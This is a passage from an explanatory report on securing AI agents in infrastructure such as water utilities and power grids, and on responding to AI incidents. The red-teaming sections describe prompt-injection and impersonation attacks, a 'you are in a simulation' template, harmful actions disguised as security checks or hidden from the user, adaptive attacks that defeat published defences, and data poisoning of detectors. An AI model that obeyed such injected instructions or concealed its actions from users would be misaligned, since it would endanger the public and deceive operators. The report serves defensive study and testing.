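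In a separate, larger experiment, the attacker wrote new messages for each crew and adapted them as it went. Only two of the models took part, with 574 valid runs each. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%, although Haiku had the best score in the replay. The two experiments used different sets of attacks, but the change in ranking may be partly because the recorded messages weren't adapted to what the crew had just said. Pretending to be someone in authority worked best, succeeding in 38% of attempts against GPT-5.4 mini and 54% against Haiku.

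Half of these runs had ten guardrails switched on, including a check on the sender's signature, a rule that two agents must agree to major actions, and a lock on certain alarms. The guardrails cut GPT-5.4 mini's failure rate from 27.1% to 20.2%, but Haiku's rose from 36.4% to 38.5%.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a guardrail's effect depends on the model behind it, and they offer two explanations. First, the guardrails check structured requests, and Haiku may put more of its harmful decisions into ordinary prose, which the guardrails can't classify. Second, the safety adviser is also a language model, and Haiku's adviser approved many requests from impostors that GPT-5.4 mini's adviser rejected.

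The rise of 2.1 points is weak evidence that guardrails made Haiku more dangerous. With about 287 runs in each group, chance could shift the difference by roughly eight points either way. The results are more convincing for normal operation with the adviser present, where the guardrails cut GPT-5.4 mini's failures from 18.1% to 1.4%, while Haiku failed in 43.1% of runs with the same protection. Operators should therefore test guardrails with the model they will use.

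These percentages don't predict how often a real plant would fail. The plant was a text simulation with 14 variables, the models were small, and each ran with a single random seed. Lee and colleagues created some of the recorded attacks against one model, so replaying them may be harder on models that share its weaknesses. The results still support CISA's advice against letting language models make safety decisions.

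### Newer models on a simulated grid

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested three more recent models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in November 2026 on a simulated local power grid with 26 solar installations. Grid companies sometimes limit solar output to stop the voltage from rising too high. The agent received requests to relax those limits and had to decide whether the voltage would stay within 5% of its normal value.

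The attacker falsified the solar installations' readings to make the grid appear to have room for more power. The agent could also read smart meters, which the attacker could not alter. A simple program that trusted the usual estimate of the grid's state carried out every unsafe request. The three models together received 174 unsafe requests and caused no voltage violation. They usually checked the meters, although nobody had told them to.

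The models did less well when a false note from the company managing the solar installations said no checks were necessary. Of 29 unsafe requests, Haiku approved two without reading any meters, Sonnet approved one and Opus approved none. When the grid company's records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase (one of the three circuits that carry the power), Haiku caused violations in 4 of 23 unsafe cases and Sonnet in one.

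The agents' caution also had a cost, because in safe cases they released only 68–76% of the solar power requested.

This is much better than the nuclear crews did, probably partly because the models were newer. But the tasks were very different. The attacker on the grid planted false data and at most one note, and could not argue with the agent over ten messages as the attacker in the nuclear test could. Testing the newest models in something like the nuclear control room would be more informative.

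### Detectors in water and power systems

Researchers were attacking the machine-learning detectors that monitor industrial plants before they began attacking agents. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early work. In 2020, Zizzo and colleagues showed that an attacker could mislead a detector while controlling only some of the readings. The same year, Erba and colleagues showed that a realistic attack has to obey the physics of the process. For example, a tank's reported level can't fall while more water flows in than out.

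Recent results suggest that the physics of a power grid still leaves attackers room to evade detection. The detector on the 14-node test grid, described earlier, did badly even though it faced only attacks that fitted the grid model. When some power lines had no meters, it caught just 26% of the false-data attacks, according to *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*. In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) simulated a larger grid and an attacker with neither a map of it nor access to the detectors. The attacker learned from the readings of the sensors it had compromised and evaded ten machine-learning detectors most of the time.

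Some detectors fail because they never receive the information they need. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* also reports tests on real network traffic from electrical substations. The detector caught 98% of the attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages, but only 11–35% of those that changed or forged the values being sent. More training can't fix this, because the detector used only the outer details of each message, such as its type and timing, and the false values were in the contents. An operator buying such a detector should ask which data it reads, then have testers falsify data it doesn't read.

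Ozbek and colleagues tested data poisoning rather than evasion. They trained 11 detectors on recordings of normal operation from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore. They then added recordings of attacks to the training data, equal to 1% of the normal data. Four of the five detectors that did best on clean data lost about half their score or more. One fell from 0.87 to 0.31, where 1 is perfect. Several simpler methods started lower but hardly changed. One that scored 0.81 on clean data never lost more than 0.05, even with ten times as much contamination.

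A utility that chose its detector by the vendor's accuracy figure could therefore have bought one of the most fragile detectors. Retraining a copy of the model on altered records, as suggested earlier, would reveal that fragility.

Training a detector on examples of attacks designed to fool it is a common remedy. The 2025 study of the same plant, *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, reports 95% accuracy after such training, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 88%, because 88% of the test records showed normal operation. The researchers also made their training examples by altering the attack data they later used to test the detector, so the test was too easy to show how the detector would cope with a new kind of attack.

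### Competitions and attackers who adapt

Public competitions let hundreds of people attack the same AI agents, which produces far more ideas than a small team could. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) used the entries from one such competition to build a test with 44 kinds of task. Most agents broke their rules on nearly every task within 10 to 100 attempts.

In a later competition on indirect prompt injection, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep this out of its final answer to the user. In one task, a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The hidden instruction about pump 14, described earlier, works the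 same way.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating these as real-world rates, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But the averages can also understate the risk to an operator whose work resembles a task on which attacks succeeded. Participants beat Opus 4.5 on 13 of the 37 tasks in the final results, despite its 0.5% average.

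The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants were still finding successful attacks when the competition ended. Some attacks also worked across many tasks and models. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes on 21 tasks and nine models.

Models have improved since then. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a prompt-injection test by Gray Swan, the company that ran this competition.

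Defences added around a model have a worse record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to make a model break its rules). Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

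One defence, called spotlighting, marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. About 1% of attacks from a fixed list succeeded against it. Researchers then used a program that wrote an attack, scored the result, rewrote the attack and tried again, and more than 95% succeeded. One rewritten attack on a similar defence presented the harmful action as a security check that the agent had to complete before doing the user's task.

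A 2026 study of leading models found the same pattern with jailbreaks (AI4I, 2026). Fixed tricks such as codes and role-play worked at most 0.2% of the time, in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all the successful jailbreaks came from a program that rewrote its request after each refusal, usually succeeding within one or two rewrites.

For an operator, a guardrail's score on a fixed list of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against someone who studies it. Testers need time to read the guardrail's refusals and try again.

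### What a clean result can show

Suppose testers send the water utility's agent 300 malicious messages and none succeeds. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The utility can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

In general, if *n* attempts all fail, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

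*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

Attackers can keep trying, so a 1% success rate per attempt may not be safe. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Tests, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
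| 5,800 | 0.05% | 5% |

These are worst cases, since the true rate could be zero. But few utilities will pay for 5,800 careful tests, and many published results are based on far fewer. *SiLR* (2026), for instance, reports no success in 60 attacks on an AI agent with a built-in safety check, and gives a range of 0 to 6% for the true success rate.

Repeating similar tests adds less information than the formula assumes. Xia's 174 unsafe requests came from only 29 grid situations, each run with two versions of the attack and three models. Xia's upper limit of 2.1% for violations treats all 174 as separate evidence. If the outcome depended entirely on the situation, there would effectively be only 29 tests, and the limit would be almost 10%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. The utility would have the same problem if its 300 messages were 30 ideas, each worded ten ways.

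Real attempts aren't equally likely to succeed either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test that used especially strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, those rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The gap is probably because attacks almost never work on some tasks and work quickly on others, so extra attempts on the harder tasks add little.

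An agent's resistance to attack also depends on how it operates. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming setting. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. Operators therefore can't assume that an agent that resisted every attack in a restricted setting will do the same when it clicks buttons on a control-room display.

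The most serious problem with the formula is that it ignores adaptation. It assumes that an attacker draws attacks at random from the same pool as the testers, but a real attacker learns from each refusal and has no reason to stay in that pool. Against Spotlighting, attacks from the fixed list succeeded about 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Sending thousands more messages from the list would only have made the testers more certain of the lower figure.

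If no attack succeeds, a utility should report that "none of these 30 kinds of attack worked", with the number of tries and whether the testers could adapt their attacks. Such a test is far too limited to support a claim like "the agent is 99% secure".

Two teams working separately can give a rough idea of how many flaws testers have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in the utility's agent, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of about 20, of which the two teams have found 16. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

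### Do the fixes work?

Xia is one of the few publications that report attacks both before and after a fix, in this case a safety check between the agent and the grid. The check compares smart-meter readings with a computer model's prediction of how much the voltage will rise, and rejects any request that would push the voltage too high.

Against the original attack, the check approved only 3.1% of unsafe requests. Xia then designed attacks for this check. One made the solar installations report that they were already running near full power, so the model predicted that lifting the limit would add very little. With attacks like this, the check approved 87%.

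Xia fixed this by basing the prediction on the grid company's own limit, which the attacker could not falsify. Xia then let the attacker choose the best remaining attack against the repaired check, and the share fell to 20%. Of the requests that would have pushed the voltage furthest over the limit, fewer than 2% got through. The red-teaming clearly caused this large improvement, but 20% is still far worse than the 3.1% that Xia would have reported without further testing.

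Before the test, Xia predicted that at least 90% of the remaining attacks would barely change the voltage forecast, but only 71% had so little effect. If the designer of a check can misjudge its weaknesses, an operator shouldn't rely on the designer's opinion that a repair will hold.

Retraining the 14-node grid detector on examples of evasion helped less. It caught 53% of the attacks instead of 26%, but its score on ordinary data fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Safeguards around Opus 4.6 also helped only partly in the test that VentureBeat described, reducing the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

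Removing information that the attacker could falsify produced the larger improvement. The defences that merely made deception harder still failed about half the time. These are only three cases, on very different systems, but they fit the earlier evidence that limiting what an agent can do is more dependable than teaching it to resist attacks.

None of these results shows that red-teaming reduces real harm, and neither do the CBEST results from British banks. Attacks on AI in plants are too rare for a single operator to learn from its own record whether red-teaming helps. Suppose an attacker sends the water utility a false delivery date once every ten years and succeeds 20% of the time. If red-teaming leads to a fix that halves the success rate, the utility will suffer one successful attack a century instead of two, a difference it would never notice.

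### Too narrow, or only reassurance?

Majumdar and colleagues also think that red-teaming usually starts too late. Armies used it to challenge a plan before committing to it, while AI companies mostly test products they have already built, when they are reluctant to hear that the product was a bad idea. They want red-teamers to ask at the outset whether the problem needs AI at all, and whom the system could harm even if it worked as intended. They add that most AI specialists overlook insiders, such as a disgruntled employee with a valid login, and that most testing is in English.

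They also object to the promotion of red-teaming as a cure for most of AI's problems, and argue that organisations can use it to reassure people without reducing the risk. This is plausible because a vendor chooses the testers, the attacks and the date, and can then advertise that its product "passed". The buyer may never learn that the testers had, say, two days and a fixed list of attacks. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke show how misleading such results can be even when everyone involved is honest.

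Supporters of red-teaming can accept much of this. Majumdar and colleagues themselves consider it part of the solution and want more of it, earlier and with people who understand the whole system. They argue that an organisation gains from knowing how its system could fail even if it decides not to fix every flaw. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attacks that had worked on its models, and gave British and American government institutes the full set. Although their competition tested models, they concluded that training models to resist attacks won't be enough and that designers also need to restrict what agents can do.

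*NRT-Bench* partly addresses the complaint about narrowness, since it tests a whole crew and measures what happens to the plant. But wider tests usually require more simulation, and a text-only reactor leaves out a great deal. An operator can avoid some of these limitations by testing its own procedures with its own staff, as in the exercise with the water utility's planners.

The criticism about reassurance applies most when a red-team test is used to certify a system, and least when it leads to a repair. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a failed attack proves very little, so red-teaming is a good way to challenge a supplier's claim that its agent can't be manipulated but a poor way to confirm it.

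Red-teaming also competes with ordinary security work for money. A small utility that knows its pump controllers still have default passwords should change those passwords before it pays for red-teaming of its AI.

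## How should an operator respond to an AI incident, and whom must it tell?

When an AI system's behavior could harm the service, the operator should first take away the system's ability to act and keep the service running without it. Finding the cause can usually wait a few hours. In the EU, many operators must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. But many AI failures, such as a model that slowly gets worse, may never meet any law's reporting threshold.

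### How an AI incident differs

NIST's main guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses a legal definition of a cybersecurity incident. It covers events that jeopardise information or a system "without lawful authority", and breaches of the law or of security policies. A stolen password fits that definition, but model drift generally doesn't, and neither does an update that a supplier was entitled to install.

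At first, though, staff often can't tell which of these they are dealing with. If the water utility's maintenance model stops flagging bad bearings, the cause could be poisoned records, new impellers or a new version of the software. CISA therefore advises operators to plan for both attacks on an AI system and failures of the system. Operators should start the plan when the AI behaves abnormally, without waiting for proof of an attack.

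The evidence is also different. After an ordinary break-in, investigators look for unusual logins and malicious files, but a forged supplier message may leave neither.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier messages and the full prompts sent to the model | Whether outside text contained instructions | The utility and the agent's vendor |
| Model version and settings | Whether the supplier changed anything | The vendor |
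| Tool calls, with times and identities | What the agent actually did | The utility's work-order system |
| The agent's stored memory, and the documents it looks things up in | Whether false information from an earlier task is still there | Either |
| Training data and old model versions | Whether someone poisoned the model, and when | The vendor, and the utility if it kept copies |
| Readings from separate sensors | Whether the equipment really was in the state the AI reported | The utility |

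ASD's ACSC warns that an agent may respond to identical prompts with different actions, so an operator can't conclude much just from replaying a suspicious message. If a message triggers a harmful action 20% of the time, one replay will miss the problem 80% of the time, and ten replays will all miss it about 11% of the time.

Restoring a backup can also bring the problem back. Suppose an intruder alters the maintenance records on 3 March, the vendor retrains the model on them on 1 April, and the utility notices on 20 May. A copy of the model from 15 April is already poisoned, and a clean copy from 15 March will become poisoned if the vendor retrains it on records saved that same day. The utility needs a model from before 1 April and records from before 3 March, so it has to keep dated copies of both for longer than an attack might go unnoticed.

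### Telling real alarms from false ones

Suppose a detector checks one reading a minute and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of normal readings. At 1,440 readings a day, staff would get about 14 false alarms a day. If a real attack or fault happens twice a year, they would see roughly 2,600 false alarms for every real incident. CISA recommends comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events, because a claim of "99% accurate" doesn't show how many of the alarms will be false.

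The utility could wait for three bad readings in a row before raising an alarm. This would delay a real alarm by only two minutes and, if errors were independent, cut false alarms to 1,440 × 0.01³ a day, or about one every two years. But errors aren't independent in practice, because a faulty sensor can give bad readings for hours. Checking against a second sensor of a different type is more reliable.

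Staff also need to be more certain before taking actions that could do more harm. Pausing the supplier-message agent for an hour causes very little disruption, so software can do it automatically. ASD's ACSC recommends rules of this kind, which restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it does something unexpected. Shutting down a treatment works could leave a city without water, so a person should make that decision, using better evidence. An attacker could trigger the automatic pause on purpose, which is another reason to have planners who can do the agent's work.

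### What to settle in advance

NIST's previous guide, from 2012, treated incident response as a separate cycle of work for a specialist team. According to Nelson and colleagues, incidents were fairly rare then and recovery usually took a day or two, while today it often takes weeks or months. Their new guide spreads the work across six functions. Three (govern, identify and protect) prepare the organisation, and the other three (detect, respond and recover) deal with the incident. Nelson and colleagues also want staff to share lessons as they learn them instead of waiting for a final review.

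The guide no longer gives detailed procedures, because these vary too much between organisations and change too often. In November 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, tried to provide such procedures for AI systems in its AI Incident Response Framework. The framework adapts NIST's approach and includes playbooks for attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning.

The utility's most useful preparation is probably in its contracts. CISA advises operators to include incident response in their cloud contracts. The utility needs to know how long the agent's vendor keeps prompts, whether the vendor can restore an earlier version of the model, and whom to call at night. If the vendor deletes prompts after seven days, nobody can investigate a message from last month.

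ASD's ACSC also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Otherwise, a routine clean-up could destroy the evidence before staff know whether anything is wrong.

### The wrong bearing

In this fictional incident, the utility uses the design described earlier, in which a "reader" turns supplier messages into forms, a "drafter" writes work orders from those forms, and a planner approves each order. Every night the utility sends the agent the same 50 test messages.

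| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, 07:10 | A fitter who has taken pump 14 apart finds that the new bearing is too small. The standby pump is supplying the hilltop district |
| 07:25 | The planner reports the bearing and sees that 6 of the 50 test answers changed overnight, when the usual number is 0 to 2. The duty manager declares an incident |
| 07:35 | IT staff withdraw the drafter's permission to create orders, then the reader's access to the mailbox |
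| 07:50 | The storeroom stops issuing parts for the 23 open orders that the agent drafted |
| 08:00 | The shift supervisor puts the standby pump under manual control. Planners start reading supplier messages themselves |
| 08:30 | IT staff copy the logs, forms, settings and parts catalogue to storage that nobody can alter. The manager asks the vendor in writing to keep its own records |
| 11:00 | The vendor confirms that it updated the reader's language model at 23:00 on Tuesday |
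| 13:00 | Replays of the order for pump 14 point to the parts catalogue |
| 15:00 | Change records show that an intruder altered four catalogue entries 19 days ago |
| 15:30 | IT staff block the stolen login. The manager starts the reports to the authorities |
| Thursday | Engineers restore a clean catalogue, and the vendor brings back the earlier model |
| Friday | The utility retests the agent |
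| Monday | The agent returns to work with fewer permissions |

The manager declares an incident after fifteen minutes, based on one wrong bearing and six odd answers. A false alarm would have meant a morning of extra work for the planners.

IT staff withdraw the agent's permissions but leave it running, because switching it off could erase its temporary memory. They also leave the maintenance model running, because it can't send commands and its output may be useful evidence. Nobody knows yet whether that model is affected, so planners ignore its ranking and schedule repairs by running hours.

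Neither AI system controls the pumps, so most of the plant stays on its ordinary automatic controls. The exception is pump 14's station, where the controls normally switch between two pumps every twelve hours. One of them has been taken apart, so somebody has to make sure the other keeps running.

**Diagnosis.** The vendor's Tuesday night update can't be the cause, though it looks like the obvious one, because the drafter wrote the order for pump 14 nine days earlier. Engineers run the saved form, which is correct, through a copy of the drafter ten times, and it chooses the wrong bearing every time. When they repeat the test with a copy of the catalogue from two months ago, it always chooses the right one.

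The catalogue's records show that somebody used the database administrator's password at 03:12 on a Friday. The utility requires a second person to check every change, but the software enforces this only on the normal editing screen, which the intruder didn't use.

The update is a separate problem. The new model reads "03/04" as 4 March instead of 3 April, and six of the test messages contain dates in that format. If the utility had stopped at the first plausible cause, it would have gone back to the old model, seen the nightly test pass, and returned the agent to service with four false entries still in the catalogue.

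The utility backs up its catalogue every Sunday. The three newest backups contain the false entries, so engineers roll back to the fourth newest. They then re-enter the 31 genuine changes staff have made since that backup, and a second person checks each one.

They also search for orders that used the altered entries, and find three of the 23 open orders and one finished job. In that job, five days earlier, a crew fitted pump 22 with a bearing that is the right size but too weak for the load. Repairing the catalogue doesn't fix the pump, so the utility stops it and replaces the bearing.

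On Friday, before the drafter returns to service, staff rerun the 50 test messages, 200 ordinary messages from the past year, and the attacks that worked in the last red-team exercise. They also add a test with a false catalogue entry. ASD's ACSC recommends increasing an agent's autonomy in stages, so for the first week back the drafter handles only routine orders, and planners compare every draft with the original message.

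For the final review, ASD's ACSC suggests Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which looks for causes in the whole system instead of a single faulty part. Here, reviewers would look beyond the stolen password and ask why the administrator's account could skip the second check and why three people trusted the catalogue without another source.

This utility was lucky that the fitter compared the bearings, the standby pump worked, and enough staff were on duty to do several jobs at once. Many operators depend on very few people. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 68% of respondents to a 2026 SANS Institute survey said losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

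### When a supplier withdraws a model

Lawfare reported that the US-ordered withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models lasted 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July 2026. There appears to be no public account of an infrastructure operator losing a service as a result, but this is only mildly reassuring because operators rarely say which models they use. The models were also probably the ones Anthropic had launched three days before the withdrawal, so few operators would have had time to depend on them. A similar order against a model that had been in use for two years could be much more disruptive.

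An operator should treat the sudden loss of a model as an incident even when no attack caused it. It should first find tasks that stopped halfway. The utility's agent might have drafted an order for a pump but not for the part the pump needs. Planners then take over, as they do in the quarterly exercise, and the manager estimates how long they can continue, since a team that can manage for a day by working late probably can't do so for 19 days.

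The next decision is whether to switch to a different model. Switching is risky because the new model may read dates differently, follow hidden instructions more readily, or work badly with the existing guardrails. Some gateway software switches to another supplier's model automatically when the first one stops responding, which would replace the model behind the utility's agent without any tests. The utility should turn this feature off, or test the reserve model in advance to the same standard as the main one.

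A contract gives little protection here because a supplier can't promise to disobey its government. An open model on the utility's own server would keep working, though it might be less capable and someone would have to maintain it.

Losing a supplier of conventional automation would be much worse. Hinton reports that SANS asked what would happen if an organisation's main automation vendor disappeared overnight, for example because of sanctions or bankruptcy. Only 10% of respondents could operate indefinitely, and 58% would have to stop within a year. 42% said changing vendors would take one to three years. An operator that lets AI become as deeply embedded as its control system could end up in the same position.

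### Whom the operator must tell

Four sets of rules matter most, and two of them apply mainly to the supplier.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system; the deployer must tell the provider and the authority immediately | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death, usually 15 for the rest | Market surveillance authority | In effect from December 2027 for infrastructure AI, when the high-risk rules start |
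| NIS2, Article 23 | Operator | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that | National cyber response team or other authority | In force through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | In force since 11 September 2026 |
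| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Operator | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | CISA | Binding only once a final rule takes effect |

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, and CISA proposed the detailed rule in 2024. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rule and moved its target to May 2026. The proposal would cover water systems that serve more than 3,300 people.

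Other deadlines are shorter. American grid companies must report certain cyber incidents within an hour of identifying them, and designated pipeline companies have 24 hours. Under DORA, European financial firms must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. The EU's data protection law has a 72-hour deadline, which could apply if an attacker copied prompts that contained customers' names. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single portal for reports under several EU laws, including NIS2.

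Of the four, only NIS2 clearly matters for the wrong bearing. No district lost water, but the incident could have caused a severe disruption if the standby pump had failed, so the utility should probably report it. The cautious choice is to count the 24 hours from 07:25 on Wednesday, when the manager declared the incident, rather than from 15:00, when staff found the intruder. In the early warning, the utility must state whether it suspects a malicious act. It can say that it does and correct this later if necessary.

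The AI Act wouldn't require a report even after December 2027, because the agent is probably not high-risk. The Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't apply to a stolen password unless the theft involved a flaw in a product or a severe incident at its manufacturer. In the United States, four false catalogue entries probably wouldn't count as a "substantial" incident.

Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A vendor that retrains a faulty pressure monitor before informing them could therefore break the law. The safest course is to take the faulty version out of service and keep a copy.

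### What the rules miss

Article 73 covers infrastructure disruption only if it is serious and irreversible, which excludes many failures. If a high-risk pressure monitor failed and half a city lost water for twelve hours, the disruption would be serious, but it might not count because engineers could reverse it. The incident would still fall under Article 73 if somebody became seriously ill as a result.

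NIS2 is broader because it covers breakdowns as well as attacks, so it would probably apply to that outage. The CER Directive places a similar 24-hour duty on designated critical entities for disruptions with other causes. American law is narrower because its definition of an incident includes NIST's wording about lawful authority. A city that lost water through model drift alone would probably have nothing to report under CIRCIA.

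These AI failures would usually fall outside all four rules:

- a model that gradually misses more faults but has not yet caused a serious outage
- a supplier's update that makes an ordinary, low-risk AI system less accurate
- a prompt injection that a guardrail or a planner stops
- an invented part number that wastes a repair crew's afternoon
- the withdrawal of a model when staff manage to keep the service running.

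It makes sense not to require a legal report for each of these incidents, since a small utility could spend more time on forms than on repairs. But taken together, the incidents would show which models are getting worse and which attacks are spreading. If the date error affects fifty utilities, each may see six odd test results and assume that it alone has the problem.

### Voluntary sharing

An operator can share information that the law doesn't require it to report. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how to do this in the United States. Anyone can report an incident or a vulnerability through an encrypted web form. CISA then sorts and analyses the report, adds information from other sources, and may publish a warning. Members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and other governments, should also email their contact there.

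Most sectors have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), such as WaterISAC for water utilities, where members exchange warnings. MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue, runs a scheme for sharing anonymised reports of AI incidents. In the EU, NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily.

The US government's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, but set no date for opening it. Such a centre could connect the fifty utilities affected by the date error, but only if it accepted reports of failures as well as attacks. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is already open, but it deals with software flaws and patches, and a model that misreads dates may not have that kind of flaw.

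A useful report would include the model's name and version, what the AI was allowed to do, what it did, and whether it was attacked, used in an attack or faulty. US agencies don't request any of this in their standard details about attacks on industrial controllers. An operator can leave out its own name and network diagrams because other operators don't need them.

### Do plans and exercises work?

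No study appears to have compared AI incidents at operators that had a response plan with those at operators that didn't. The existing evidence covers ordinary cyber incidents and comes mostly from surveys.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* consisted of two discussions of imaginary AI incidents with companies, US agencies and foreign partners, held to find better ways to share information and work together. That is a sensible use of an exercise, but it can't show whether anyone would recover faster from a real incident.

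In the SANS survey, 46% of organisations that test their plans every year and include their control systems in their wider continuity plans thought they could restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are predictions, and testing may not explain the difference, because well-organised companies may both test more and have better equipment. Hinton also mentions research by Cohesity, a data backup vendor, which found that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

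An earlier SANS survey (2025) reported that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. This fits the idea that preparation limits damage even when it doesn't prevent attacks. But regulated sites tend to be larger and richer, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of response plans from those of other regulatory requirements.

The exercises that do take place often leave out the people who would run the plant. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that security leaders require enterprise IT security staff in 83% of their industrial exercises, but plant managers and frontline staff in only 58%. In the wrong-bearing incident, a fitter made the discovery and a shift supervisor kept the water flowing. An exercise without people in those roles would mostly test communication within the IT department.

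There is even less evidence on reporting. Nobody knows the total number of AI incidents, so nobody can say what share of them operators report. Hinton cites a survey by the security company Claroty in which less than a quarter of respondents said that an industrial cyber incident had led to an insurance claim. This suggests that insurers' records would be a poor substitute for incident reports, although many losses may have been too small to claim for.

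### Where the 15% figure comes from

The 15% figure for manual operation comes from the SANS Institute's *2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey*, published on 10 November. SANS asked 696 people who work in industrial security whether their critical processes could keep producing safely for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without the central control system.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
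| Partially capable | 34% |
| Don't know | 40% |
| Remainder, presumably "not capable" | 11% |

The largest group didn't know, so the figure doesn't mean that 85% of plants would stop. Their answer is worrying in a different way, because they could have found out by running a test.

SANS separately asked senior security executives what would happen if attackers fully compromised the company's ordinary IT. All of those who answered expected production to continue, 38% of them indefinitely and 62% for a time on manual controls. SANS contrasts this confidence with the practitioners' doubts, but some of the gap may come from the difference in questions, since losing the office network is a much smaller problem than losing the control system. Hinton also notes that SANS doesn't say how many executives answered.

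Other SANS surveys give much higher figures. In a survey of the water sector, 61% of facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually. In a wider 2023 survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during an incident. SANS did not report a 48-hour minimum for either figure, and running pumps by hand for three days is far harder than doing so for an afternoon.

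Suppose manual operation takes six people at a time. Twelve people can cover two days in 12-hour shifts. To continue for weeks with proper rest, the utility would need about four crews, or 24 people, who all know how to run the system manually.

The survey has other limits. Seven vendors sponsored it, including several that sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. The answers are opinions, not test results, and people who answer a security survey may not be typical of the industry. A random sample of 696 people would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but there is no reason to think this sample was random.

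The question's main limitation for AI is that it covers the loss of the whole control system. An operator that loses only an AI component can usually return to conventional automation, which is much easier than running without a control system. The 15% figure is a fair warning for a plant that has let AI replace its ordinary controls, or whose attackers disable both. It has little relevance to the water utility, whose pumps would run normally without either of its AI systems.

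Industry groups are now pressing operators to test their own response and recovery. *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* (Geller, 2026) reports on one such call from the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a trade group. The OT Cyber Coalition wants Congress and the administration to make resilience a central aim of AI security policy. A single operator can start smaller. The water utility, which already works without its AI for one day each quarter, could extend one of those days to a week to see whether its planners can keep up once the backlog grows.

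## Does AI need security duties of its own?

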